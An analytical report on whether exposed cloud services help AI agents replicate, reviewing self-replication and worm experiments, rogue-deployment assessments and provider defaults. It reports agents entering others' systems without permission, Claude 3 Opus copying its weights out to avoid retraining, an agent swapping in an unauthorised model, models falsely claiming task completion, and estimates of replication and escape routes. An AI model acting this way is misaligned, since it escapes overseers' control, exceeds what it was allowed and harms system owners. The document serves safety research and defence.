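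The known cases can't show how often agents use exposed services, because incidents that nobody notices go unreported. Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence, on 20 July, that its own agents might be responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company's search. Two of the three organisations Anthropic contacted had not known that anyone had entered their systems.

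Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January 2026, that the first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company discovered it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. This is fairly good evidence that such incidents were rare in Anthropic's own tests and training runs, to the extent that an automated search can detect them. It doesn't show how common they are at other developers, or among people who download an open-weight model and keep no transcripts.

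## Laboratory tests of AI self-replication

Nobody has reported that the agents in the recorded cases copied a model onto a stranger's machine, so the evidence on replication comes from controlled experiments. Researchers put an agent in a closed network, ask it to copy itself or another model, and record how far it gets. The results depend heavily on what the researchers supply. A test that gives the agent a login and a suitable machine leaves out much of what would make replication hard outside the lab.

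### Four separate abilities

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*, a broad set of tests that divides replication into four abilities. An agent has to obtain model weights, possibly by extracting them from a guarded system, and obtain money or computing power. It then has to get itself running on new computers and persist there, keeping its access and staying out of human control for long periods.

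UK AISI tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. On 15 of the families, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in only nine families. A model that succeeds on just 7% of its attempts would meet the standard.

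The models were good at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency. They were worst at getting onto new computers and staying on them, and they struggled to get model weights past realistic protections. All of them failed a simulated identity check that required a selfie and a matching photograph of an ID.

UK AISI tested the abilities separately, so a model that passed every task might still fail to combine them. Models also sometimes failed for reasons that had little to do with ability, such as claiming to have finished a task without doing anything, or noticing that they were in a simulation and refusing to continue.

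Measured replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to a later UK AISI report cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). These overall scores don't show which of the four abilities improved. The experiments published since RepliBench mostly concern getting onto new computers, where progress has been clear. They provide much less evidence about stealing guarded weights, because the models that copied themselves were ones anyone can download. UK AISI expected results on the identity check to improve soon because better image generators had come out after its tests.

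Some developers gave replication less weight in their safety rules over the same period. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether a model can be released, and Anthropic removed it from the abilities that trigger one of its stricter levels of protection.

### Copying to a machine the agent may use

Before RepliBench came out, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had achieved complete self-replication.

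The group's larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, followed in March 2025 and covered 32 models, with ten attempts each. The researchers told each agent to create a running copy of itself on another machine, without explaining how. An attempt succeeded if both the copied model and its scaffolding were running there and responding to requests.

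Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two succeeded in seven attempts out of ten, and one with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in three. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate, since seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The researchers gave the agent much of what it needed, including a valid login. The agent used the login to request the target machine, which came with a data-centre graphics processor. The weights and start-up scripts were already in the agent's own files. The researchers had deliberately left some items off the list of required software, so the agent had to notice the omissions and install the missing software. Both "machines" were containers on one physical computer.

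The Fudan results are therefore good evidence that fairly small models could install themselves by early 2025, but they provide no evidence that those models could find a machine, get into it without permission or keep access to it. The group also reported successful attempts in harder conditions, including some in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned of a planned shutdown and copied itself without explicit instructions.

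*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, compares the larger Fudan study with RepliBench. It rates the Fudan study as making autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and RepliBench as making it "weakly implausible", and describes their conclusions as opposed. They conflict less than this suggests, because RepliBench included earning money and passing identity checks, while the Fudan group gave its agents everything they would have needed money or an identity to get. The same model could easily do well on the Fudan task and badly on RepliBench. The review also notes that neither study showed an agent replicating over a long period against realistic obstacles.

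### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reported tests in which an agent had to break into its target before copying anything. Each test used two containers. One held the agent and a set of model weights, and the other ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted one common security flaw. They told the agent to get into the second container and install a working copy of the model there. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

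The table gives the results for the first target. The success rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Runs without refusal | All runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model's | 2 | 36 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Another model's | 6 | 37 | 43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model's | 29 | 36 | 40 | 81% |
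| GPT-5 | Another model's | 0 | 47 | 50 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Another model's | 0 | 85 | 127 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Another model's | 12 | 36 | 82 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 | 47 | 124 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 | 25 | 26 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 | 31 | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 | 48 | 59 | 33% |

Only the four Qwen models, open-weight models from Alibaba, were trying to replicate themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT private, so those agents installed the largest of the four Qwen models. The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well Claude can install another company's model on a machine it has broken into. Air and colleagues use it to estimate what open-weight models may be able to do once they catch up.

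The smallest Qwen model matched GPT-5.4, but the comparison is loose because the two ran on different scaffolding and GPT-5.4 had much larger weights to move, about 119 gigabytes. GPT-5.4 also refused more than half the time. If refusals count as failures, it succeeded in 15% of runs and the small Qwen model in 27%.

Breaking in was often easier than producing a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. The small Qwen model took control in 28 runs and produced 16 working copies. An open service would have let these agents skip the break-in, but they would still have had to complete the later steps, where many of them failed.

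Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They saved the state of a successful copy of the largest Qwen model, restarted it and gave it a new target. The copy succeeded in 10 of 114 runs. At the next stage, 6 of the 94 runs without a refusal succeeded.

The smallest Qwen model then spread in a chain from one rented machine to three others in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first instruction. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and each copy broke into the next machine through a different planted flaw. This is convincing evidence that such a chain is possible, but at the model's usual success rate of one in three, three successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time.

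Air and colleagues acknowledge that their tests were far from ordinary conditions. Each target application had one easy flaw and no defences, and stored a login for the underlying machine, which real applications rarely do. The researchers told the agent which target to attack and made sure the target had a suitable graphics processor. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable machines that have such a processor and are easy to break into.

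That is much more cautious than what Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and a co-author of the paper, told the press. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes him as saying that the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. The article also quotes the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, who compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

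In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, an expert named Watkins objects that moving a large model, at hundreds of gigabytes, across a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious. Watkins is more worried about human attackers who use AI. The point about size is strong for an ordinary office but weaker for a data centre or an AI company, where people move files of that size all the time. Even the largest Qwen model would take only about 16 minutes to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. In some runs, the agent instead downloaded the public weights from Hugging Face. Watkins's objection applies best to the most capable models, which are probably too large for most machines an agent might capture.

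### Spreading through a whole network

The University of Toronto worm had to choose its own targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe 15 runs in which they released it from one machine into an isolated imitation of a company network and left it alone for seven days. The worm ran on an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor.

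On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Its copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. Guan and colleagues say the worm took over 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure seems to count only the machines on which the worm had correctly identified a weakness, which averaged 31.3.

The worm took full control in only 44% of its attempts, and the failures were usually due to mistakes in its attack code. But its copies kept attacking the machines where earlier attempts had failed, and many of these attacks eventually succeeded. The worm spread slowly, taking about five days to reach half the network, whereas WannaCry, a conventional worm, reached hundreds of thousands of machines within days in 2017.

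Guan and colleagues present the worm as running its model on stolen hardware, which they tested separately from the 15 main runs. In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of processors in the laboratory, because they had too few graphics processors to run several networks at once. In the separate test, they attached real graphics processors to the target machines, and the worm got its model running on them in 68.8% of 32 attempts. They accept that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single captured processor.

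Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a graphics processor, and copies of the worm on the others were designed to send queries to a model elsewhere. Most of the 20.4 copies therefore contained only the scaffolding. In a real outbreak, defenders who found the few machines running the model could disable many of the other copies, unless the worm captured more graphics processors in time.

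The researchers also supplied ready-made tools for copying and starting the worm, because the model made too many errors when it did this from scratch. With the tools, copying succeeded on 88% of the machines the worm had taken over. This rate partly reflects the researchers' programming, though the model still had to solve problems when an installation failed.

Every machine had at least one planted weakness. None had antivirus software or an active firewall, and all could contact one another. Guan and colleagues say they did not test whether the worm could find a few weak machines in a well-protected network, or survive people's attempts to remove it. For safety reasons, they also left out features that would have helped it hide.

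The planted weaknesses included known software flaws and careless settings, such as exposed interfaces and default passwords, so some of the machines may have resembled the exposed services that scans find. In an additional test, the worm took full control of a machine running the Marimo notebook in 13 of 27 attempts. It used published information, made available by the researchers, about a flaw that became public after the model's training had ended, so the attack did not depend on missing authentication.

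### Small devices that required no login

Anthropic ran experiments in October 2026 to test whether replication needs powerful machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they gave it. They conclude that small models may be months from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes.

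The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two other experiments from the same work. In one, the researchers split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 inexpensive Android television boxes. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to attack a single target.

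In the other test, Zhou and Freeman put eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices behind a firewall. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole copying cycle and reached all eight machines in four out of five trials. No other open-weight model they tested completed the cycle. Zhou and Freeman write that models with 30 billion weights or fewer can already do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them.

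The imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so this experiment comes closest to an agent finding an exposed service. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the lack of a login also makes their result an upper bound on what would happen outside the laboratory. Their concession that the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2 is at least as important. The model directed the copying from a separate server, and none of the devices ended up running it.

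Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency, and that Anthropic had designed them to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the technology site The Register. The business professor Ethan Mollick was more sympathetic and called the work a reminder to watch for such thresholds. A Reuters report, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), noted that the researchers had removed some security steps.

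Kurtzer is right that an agent doesn't have to hack a device that anyone can access. The objection about self-replication is also strong under the definition used here, because the directing model stayed on its own server. But if the researchers had simply designed the test to succeed, the other open-weight models should have passed it too. The result distinguishes models that can carry out a long copying task from those that can't.

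The forecast is less well supported than the measurements. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports the warning that cheap models may soon spread across household gadgets by themselves. No single experiment tested that whole scenario. The television boxes ran a model but did not copy it, and a larger model directed the copying, which took place on imitation devices. Zhou and Freeman assume that small models will keep improving at their past rate, and roughly estimate that one would then match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. Even then, they expect such a replicator to be slow, taking days to double in number.

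### Ability and inclination

In nearly all of these tests, researchers asked the agents to replicate, so the success rates measure what agents can do when told to. There is less evidence about whether agents would try to replicate on their own. Air and colleagues report that UK AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose.

Other researchers have provoked such attempts. Air and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus had learned from documents that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It took the opportunity to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control group. They also cite a study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when under pressure to keep a service running and given access to a group of machines. These results suggest that replication can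 become a means to another goal, but the experimenters set up both the goal and the opportunity.

The refusals in Palisade's tests are weak evidence in the other direction. The Qwen models often objected that the task was unauthorised, but whether they objected depended on how the researchers worded the task. Refusal training is also easy to remove from an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can train it further.

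### How the experiments compare

The last column shows whether an experiment used services that were open to anyone, as opposed to flaws that researchers had planted.

| Experiment | What the researchers supplied | Main result | Did the agent's own model run on the new machine? | Openly accessible services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench, 2025 | Separate tasks with simulated outside services | Best model passed 15 of 20 task families | Not tested from start to finish | No |
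| Fudan University, March 2025 | Valid login, target machine, weights and start-up scripts | 11 of 32 models succeeded at least once | Yes | No |
| Palisade Research, May 2026 | Named target with a planted flaw and a suitable processor | Up to 33% success for models copying themselves | Yes, for the Qwen models | No |
| University of Toronto, June 2026 | Network of weak machines and tools for copying | Copies on 20.4 of 33 machines on average | Only in a separate test, in 68.8% of 32 attempts | Possibly some, among the planted weaknesses |
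| Anthropic, October 2026 | Eight imitation devices and a separate server for the model | All eight devices reached in four of five trials | No | Yes, but prepared by the researchers |

Anthropic's copying experiment is the only one that clearly depended on missing authentication, and its open devices imitated small consumer products. None of the researchers tested their agents on a realistic sample of the notebooks, build servers and cluster managers that scans find. Such a sample would include many machines without a graphics processor and some that other intruders already occupied.

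Persistence was one of the weakest abilities in 2025 and is still the one with the least evidence. Palisade stopped its longest chain after less than three hours, and the Toronto worm ran for a week on a network where nobody was trying to remove it.

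## Whether open services lower the bar for rogue replication

In nearly all the laboratory tests, researchers gave the agent a machine to copy itself to. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to get its own machines, and an exposed service is one way to do that without paying. How much this helps depends on what else replication requires and how easily the agent could get the same computing power elsewhere.

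### Where computing comes into the threat model

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes set out METR's rogue replication threat model in 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites it for three abilities: acquiring computing power, copying model weights to new servers, and adapting to obstacles such as shutdown attempts. Adding a starting point gives four steps.

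1. A capable model gets out of its developer's control, because somebody releases the weights or because a thief, possibly the model itself, takes them.
2. Agents running the model acquire computing.
3. They copy the weights to the new machines and start more agents there.
4. They adapt when owners, companies or governments try to stop them.

Agents first need computing at step 2, but they have to repeat that step for every further copy and every time they lose a machine. In METR's 2023 version, an agent could earn money to buy computing. An exposed service would let it skip the earning. The service doesn't help with step 1, since a stranger's notebook doesn't contain a developer's private weights, and it helps with step 4 only if new services appear as fast as old ones close.

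METR has since given rogue replication lower priority, and others have argued for doing so. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a forum post, takes the opposite view and calls for a treaty against the spread of dangerous models. One commenter on the post argues for lower priority because, while escaped agents were struggling to survive, people would be deliberately running millions of other models, some on very sensitive work. The commenter finds those models much more worrying, and also reports that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation METR grew out of, regrets how far people treat replication as a threat in its own right.

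Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* adds that an agent running unsupervised inside its developer's data centre could be substantially worse than one running on stolen weights outside, because it might have much more computing power and could interfere with the company's work.

These arguments are about how much harm replicating agents would do compared with other AI systems. They don't show that replication would be difficult, so they leave open whether exposed services make it easier.

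### What agents could start but not sustain

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), its main risk study of the year, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin a rogue deployment, defined as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI.

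METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that "small" meant an agent could take about as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and escape casual notice. David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile model, estimated that the company would catch a real one within days, or at most weeks. The agents were poor at the parts that called for judgement. The best internal Anthropic models did little better than guessing when METR asked them to tell effective strategies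 from ineffective ones in a set of 32.

According to the same account, Claude Opus 4.7 made no money in four runs when given $5,000 and four days of internet access and told to make as much as it could.

It also describes a motive unrelated to survival. Agents often have a fixed computing budget for a task, and training rewards them for appearing to finish, so taking extra computing can look like a way to succeed. In one case, the account for the paid model that Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use had run out of credit, so it searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. This was a small and harmless case, but an exposed service could easily fill the same need. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

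METR acknowledges that the report has limits. Any company could have withdrawn without the public knowing, companies could redact private information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims it couldn't firmly defend and didn't need for its conclusions. The assessment also covers only one month, and METR expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months. It planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

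The July attack on Hugging Face fits the pattern fairly well. OpenAI's agents kept their foothold for four and a half days while the host did not know what they were doing, and lost it the day Hugging Face contacted Modal. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, still considered agents relatively bad at hiding their actions, because recent incidents had left plenty of evidence in logs and in the agents' own reasoning. Rein links to an OpenAI case in which monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

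An agent that had escaped its developer would start with fewer resources than one still inside, but it would also be less closely monitored. Much of the evidence Rein mentions is in the developer's records, which wouldn't cover an agent running its own weights elsewhere. METR's reassuring findings also depend on a company that investigates, and someone who has left a notebook server open for a month is probably not doing so.

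### The case that open services matter

An agent needs no money to use an exposed service. Renting a data-centre graphics processor costs three or four dollars an hour, or well over $2,000 a month. A company can easily afford that, but it is a serious obstacle for an agent that earned nothing in four attempts. An agent that can't pay rent could keep running only on computing that somebody else pays for. Cryptocurrency miners hijack machines for a similar reason, since mining on a rented one usually costs more than it earns.

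An agent can use an exposed code-execution service without proving its identity. That was a clear advantage in 2025, when every model tested in RepliBench failed the identity check, but newer models may do better.

An agent that uses an open code-execution service doesn't have to find or exploit a software flaw. This matters most for weaker agents, and Palisade's experiments allow a rough estimate of the benefit. The smallest Qwen model took control of its target in 28 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse, and produced a working copy in 16. If every target had been open, and the model had then done as well as it did after breaking in, its success rate would have risen from 33% to about 57%. Claude Opus 4 would have gained nothing, because it already got into every target and failed afterwards.

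Air and colleagues distinguish agents that replicate on their own initiative from agents that people deliberately release to spread. They think even people with few resources may soon be able to release agents this way. Such a person could start with public weights, so the model wouldn't need to escape from anywhere. Exposed services would provide free machines, which would suit somebody with little money and modest skills, so these services may lower the bar for human misuse sooner than for agents acting alone.

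Routing traffic through an exposed service also hides where it came from, so an investigator has to find the machine's owner before learning much more. In July, Hugging Face reached a cooperative host within days, but many exposed machines belong to people who would be slower to answer.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that, in the longer term, once agents copy themselves and change in the process, copies that are better at avoiding detection or making money will tend to replace the others. A supply of free machines could give less capable early copies more chances to improve. This is speculative because it requires copies to survive for many generations and pass on their improvements, and nobody has shown either outside a closed network.

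### The case against

Most exposed services are probably too small to run a capable model. Researchers have confirmed graphics processors on only a few of them, chiefly in the Ray clusters that criminals hijacked for mining. Air and colleagues point out that a strong agent acting on its own would also first have to exfiltrate its weights or recreate them, and might then need specialised equipment and substantially more hardware than the small models in their tests.

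*The Closing Window* is more pessimistic. It argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. That may be true of a rack of graphics processors in a private building, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a machine with a few gigabytes of memory that somebody rented to run a notebook.

An exposed machine is also an unreliable host, because owners switch machines off and rival intruders delete each other's programs. Losing a relay does an agent little harm, but losing a copy of the model also means losing any work that copy hadn't saved elsewhere.

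Kinniment and colleagues worried about thousands or millions of copies of an agent. The 2021 scan found 3,199 open notebooks, CI systems and cluster managers, which would support only the bottom of that range even if every one could host a model. The count is a lower bound and some cluster managers control many machines, but it would have to be several hundred times too low for exposed services to support a million copies.

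A replicating agent with a small model would also have to earn or steal money in competition with people and companies using much stronger models. Free computing would mean it didn't have to pay for servers, but wouldn't make its work more valuable. An agent that aimed only to copy itself could ignore this problem while the free machines lasted.

An exposed service is only one way to get computing without paying. OpenAI's agents used published logins in July, and those would still have been available if every exposed service had been closed.

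### Renting compared with stealing

Commenters on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* argue over how escaped agents would get computing power. The sceptics concede that online crime is hard to stop, so the agents might well get money. But the agents would then have to buy computing power from companies, and the sceptics think those purchases would be relatively easy to block. They add that a larger population of agents is easier to detect.

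Their opponents doubt that anyone could block the purchases without shutting out ordinary customers. Suitable processors are spread around the world, many sellers make only light identity checks, and a country that wanted the business could keep its rules lax. One of these commenters thinks a roughly human-level agent might be difficult to shut down completely even if governments made a concerted effort. But this commenter doesn't claim such agents would get even 5% of the world's graphics processors, and expects governments could keep them from getting most of the supply. Another thinks buying and stealing are both plausible and isn't sure which would work better.

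For a strong agent, renting seems better than using exposed services. A rented machine has known hardware and no rival intruders, and it stays available while the customer pays. Exposed services have none of these advantages. The commenters are also mostly discussing machines with several data-centre processors each, which few exposed services are known to have. The sceptics' best point is that payment leaves a record and gives the seller a reason to ask questions. Stolen computing avoids both problems, but the victim may notice.

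Another commenter expects replication directed by people to come before rogue replication. A company might rent more and more machines for profitable agents and gradually leave them to run on their own. Those agents would not need exposed notebook servers because the company would pay for their machines.

If sellers made renting machines much harder for anonymous customers, free machines would become more attractive to agents that can now choose between the two. How attractive would depend on how many free machines there are and what they can run.

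### A rough estimate of the supply

The 3,199 open services from June 2021 are the best starting point, because no newer count covers the same software. After four weeks, 53.5% of all the open machines in that study were still open. If they closed at a steady rate, the share still open after *t* days was

0.535^(*t*/28)

which falls to one half after about 31 days. Of the 3,199 services, about 1,600 would remain after one month, 800 after two and 400 after three.

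New services open as others close. For the total to stay level, about 71 would have to open each day, or about 26,000 a year. The number of services open at one time limits how many copies could exist at once, not the yearly total.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- **The rate of loss was steady.** In fact about a tenth of the machines closed in the first six hours. For those that lasted longer, half would be gone after about 37 days.
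- **All types closed at the same rate.** The 53.5% includes website systems and database panels, and notebooks stayed open longer than CI systems.
- **A machine that went offline was lost for good.** Some may have come back at another address.
- **The 2021 total still holds.** Safer defaults may have reduced it, and the growth of AI software may have raised it.
- **Each service was real, unoccupied and equal to one machine.** Decoys and other intruders make the usable total smaller, while cluster managers with many machines make it larger.

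The table compares the machines' memory with the size of a model. It assumes four bits (half a byte) per weight and a small rented server with eight gigabytes of memory, though many such servers have less.

| Model size | Memory for the weights | On a server with 8 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights | 4.5 GB | Fits, with 3.5 GB left for everything else |
| 30 billion weights | 15 GB | Needs nearly twice the memory |
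| 1 trillion weights | 500 GB | Needs more than 60 times the memory |

A model that fits in a server's memory may still run slowly. The server has to read all of an ordinary model's weights to produce each token. If it can read 20 gigabytes of memory a second, a plausible figure for a small share of a larger machine, a 4.5-gigabyte model would produce at most about four tokens a second. A 500-token reply would then take about two minutes, and processing a long set of instructions first could take much longer. An agent might manage simple work at that speed, but small models make a lot of mistakes, and it would be slow to recover from them.

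The most important unknown is the share of exposed services that have a graphics processor and enough memory. If one in a hundred could run a 30-billion-weight model at a useful speed, there would be 32 such services on the day of the scan, and 16 of them would remain a month later. If one in ten could, there would be 320 on the day of the scan. Both percentages are assumptions, and the true share could lie outside that range. An error in the total count would probably change the number of usable services by a factor of a few, whereas the uncertainty about hardware could change it by a factor of ten or more.

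Open model servers are separate from code-execution services and more numerous. Xu and colleagues found 16,059 Ollama servers on the last day of their study, about five times the 2021 total for code-execution services, and many evidently already run small models. But an agent could normally only use the models on these servers, as the attackers Symantec described intended to do, and could not install itself there.

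### How the answer depends on the agent and the use

A weak agent here means one that can run commands and follow instructions but can't reliably earn money, pass an identity check or break into a defended system. A strong agent can do most of those things. The strongest models of late 2026 are much better at hacking than a weak agent, but there is much less evidence that they can support themselves financially.

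Exposed services lower the bar most clearly for relays. Almost all of the machines have enough memory, so the estimate of thousands at a time needs little reduction except to exclude machines whose owners restrict outgoing connections. A relay may give a weak agent something it couldn't otherwise get, but for a strong agent it is mostly a convenience. A strong agent could probably find another route, as OpenAI's agents did when they downloaded the same file with and without the foothold. A relay doesn't let either kind of agent survive the loss of its model.

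Exposed services give a rogue agent modest help with ordinary computing. A typical exposed server can run scaffolding and scripts, but renting a similar one costs only a few dollars a month. Free access therefore helps a weak agent that lacks money or an acceptable identity, but makes little difference to a strong agent that has both. Any copies of the scaffolding an agent made this way would still depend on whoever supplied the model.

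Exposed services probably make it only slightly easier at present for rogue agents to host their own weights. Weak agents would benefit most from free, open machines, and the small models they use are the most likely to fit. But the smallest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests had 27 billion weights, and it copied itself to a machine that already had a suitable processor. A strong agent would usually need far more memory than an exposed service offers. It might find a large enough open cluster, but only rarely, and an agent able to steal its own weights could probably also rent or steal better hardware.

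This last judgement is the most likely to go out of date, because small models keep improving while the machines stay the same size. If a 9-billion-weight model could do what the 27-billion-weight one did, its weights would need 4.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 13.5, and many servers that are now too small could hold a copy.

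## What cloud providers could do and what is known to work

Cloud providers can reduce the number of open services or limit what strangers can do with the ones that stay open. Reducing the number hinders relaying, ordinary computing and model hosting, but some limits that work against cryptocurrency miners would hardly affect a relay.

### Safer defaults

Jupyter Notebook is the best test of a safer default because its makers introduced one when the program was already popular. From December 2016, new installations came with a random password, and owners who didn't want one had to turn it off.

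Karl and colleagues report that notebooks running very old versions made up less than 5% of their 2021 scan but 80% of the open notebooks. Since 313 of the 9,549 notebooks were open, at least half of the old ones were open, compared with about 0.7% of the rest. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that most of the open notebooks ran releases from slightly after the change, so their owners must have turned the password off. These two statements contradict each other, and if the second is right, the new default achieved much less.

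Some owners certainly turned off the password requirement. It had locked out people who had used the same notebook for years, and a question about it on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow drew more than 80,000 views. The accepted answer explained how to remove the password but warned that this was very unsafe.

Hadoop kept its open default. Karl and colleagues found open copies spread fairly evenly across its old and new releases, so people were still installing open copies in 2021. Apart from website systems, every product that had at least about 5% of its reachable copies open also had an open default.

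Software makers can adopt a safer default with little effort, but it takes years to spread. Half of the notebooks in the scan ran releases that were at least 17 months old, dating from January 2020 or earlier. A cloud company can act faster with software it installs for its customers, because it can change the default for every new machine on the same day. It doesn't have this control over software that customers install themselves.

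### Modal's defaults

Modal says it never opens sandboxes to strangers by default, which is accurate for the sandboxes themselves. According to Modal's *Networking and security*, a new sandbox can't accept any incoming connections.

Visitors can also reach a sandbox indirectly, through another program that forwards their requests, and some of those programs have a different default. According to Modal's *Proxy Tokens*, as of late November 2026, its Servers and Endpoints products require a token unless the customer turns this off. Web Functions, small programs that respond to web requests, are public unless the customer adds a setting. Modal's *Proxy Auth Tokens* gives an example from June 2026, a month before the attack, in which a web function with no extra setting accepts requests from anyone.

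The customer's application received code at a public address and ran it in a sandbox. Modal didn't say which product the customer had used, but if a Web Function handled those requests, the application was public by default. A private default might have made no difference, because the customer apparently wanted everyone to be able to use the application.

Private defaults evidently work for this kind of business. Beam's *Creating a Public Endpoint* describes a similar service where every endpoint requires a token until the customer removes the requirement. The drawback is that ordinary websites and addresses that receive automatic messages from other companies' systems have to be public. If most customers have to remove the token requirement, they may soon do it without thinking.

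A narrower rule would require an extra confirmation only when a public program starts sandboxes to run visitors' code, so ordinary public websites would be unaffected. Modal runs both the program and the sandboxes, so it could presumably recognise these cases from its own records. The customer in July would probably have confirmed, but the confirmations would have given Modal a list of the few applications that most needed other limits.

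By November, Modal also let a customer's managers block public addresses across a whole project or company, so that an attempt to publish one fails. This helps against an employee's mistake, but not when the managers themselves want a public demonstration.

The companies that host MCP servers could similarly require a login by default. Padilla names five popular hosting platforms that give a new server a public address without requiring a login, and the protocol treats OAuth as optional, so a server is open unless its developer adds a login. A platform could change this for thousands of small servers at once, including forgotten tests that their developers will never secure.

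### Public demonstrations and customers' responsibility

Modal advises customers to protect anything public by requiring authentication, accepting connections only from approved network addresses, restricting outgoing connections to what the program needs, and treating all code and input from users as untrusted. The first two measures would defeat the purpose of a demonstration meant for everyone, but the last two are compatible with it and would have mattered most in July.

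Teaching is an easier case, because a teacher knows who the students are. Modal lets customers create a token that forms part of a web link, so a teacher could send each student a link and no student would need an account. The token can also carry a label identifying the student. Links do leak, and in July OpenAI's agents used several logins that people had published by accident. But an agent would have to find the link first, which is harder than finding an address that accepts everyone.

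Providers often answer criticism by pointing out that customers are responsible for their own settings. This arrangement makes sense because only the customer knows whether a service is supposed to be public. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler accepts that the July exposure came from the customer's configuration, and advises companies to check that their own staff haven't left anything similar open. It also suggests asking cloud and sandbox companies whether their contracts require them to notify a customer affected by an incident elsewhere on a shared platform.

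Contracts of that kind protect the provider's customers, but Hugging Face was attacked from Modal's platform, not as a user of it. The owner of an open relay may lose almost nothing when a stranger uses it to attack somebody else, so has little reason to spend time closing it. That is the strongest argument for giving providers some of the responsibility. They can change a default or add a warning once for all their customers, with far less effort than if thousands of owners each had to act separately.

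### Finding open services

Owners can't close a service they don't know is open. Karl and colleagues tried two commercial scanners. One detected five of the 18 problems and the other detected three, two of them the same, so an owner who used both would have learned of only six. The scanner that detected three also listed four more applications as information rather than as problems. Its scan took several hours, during which intruders got into several of the decoys.

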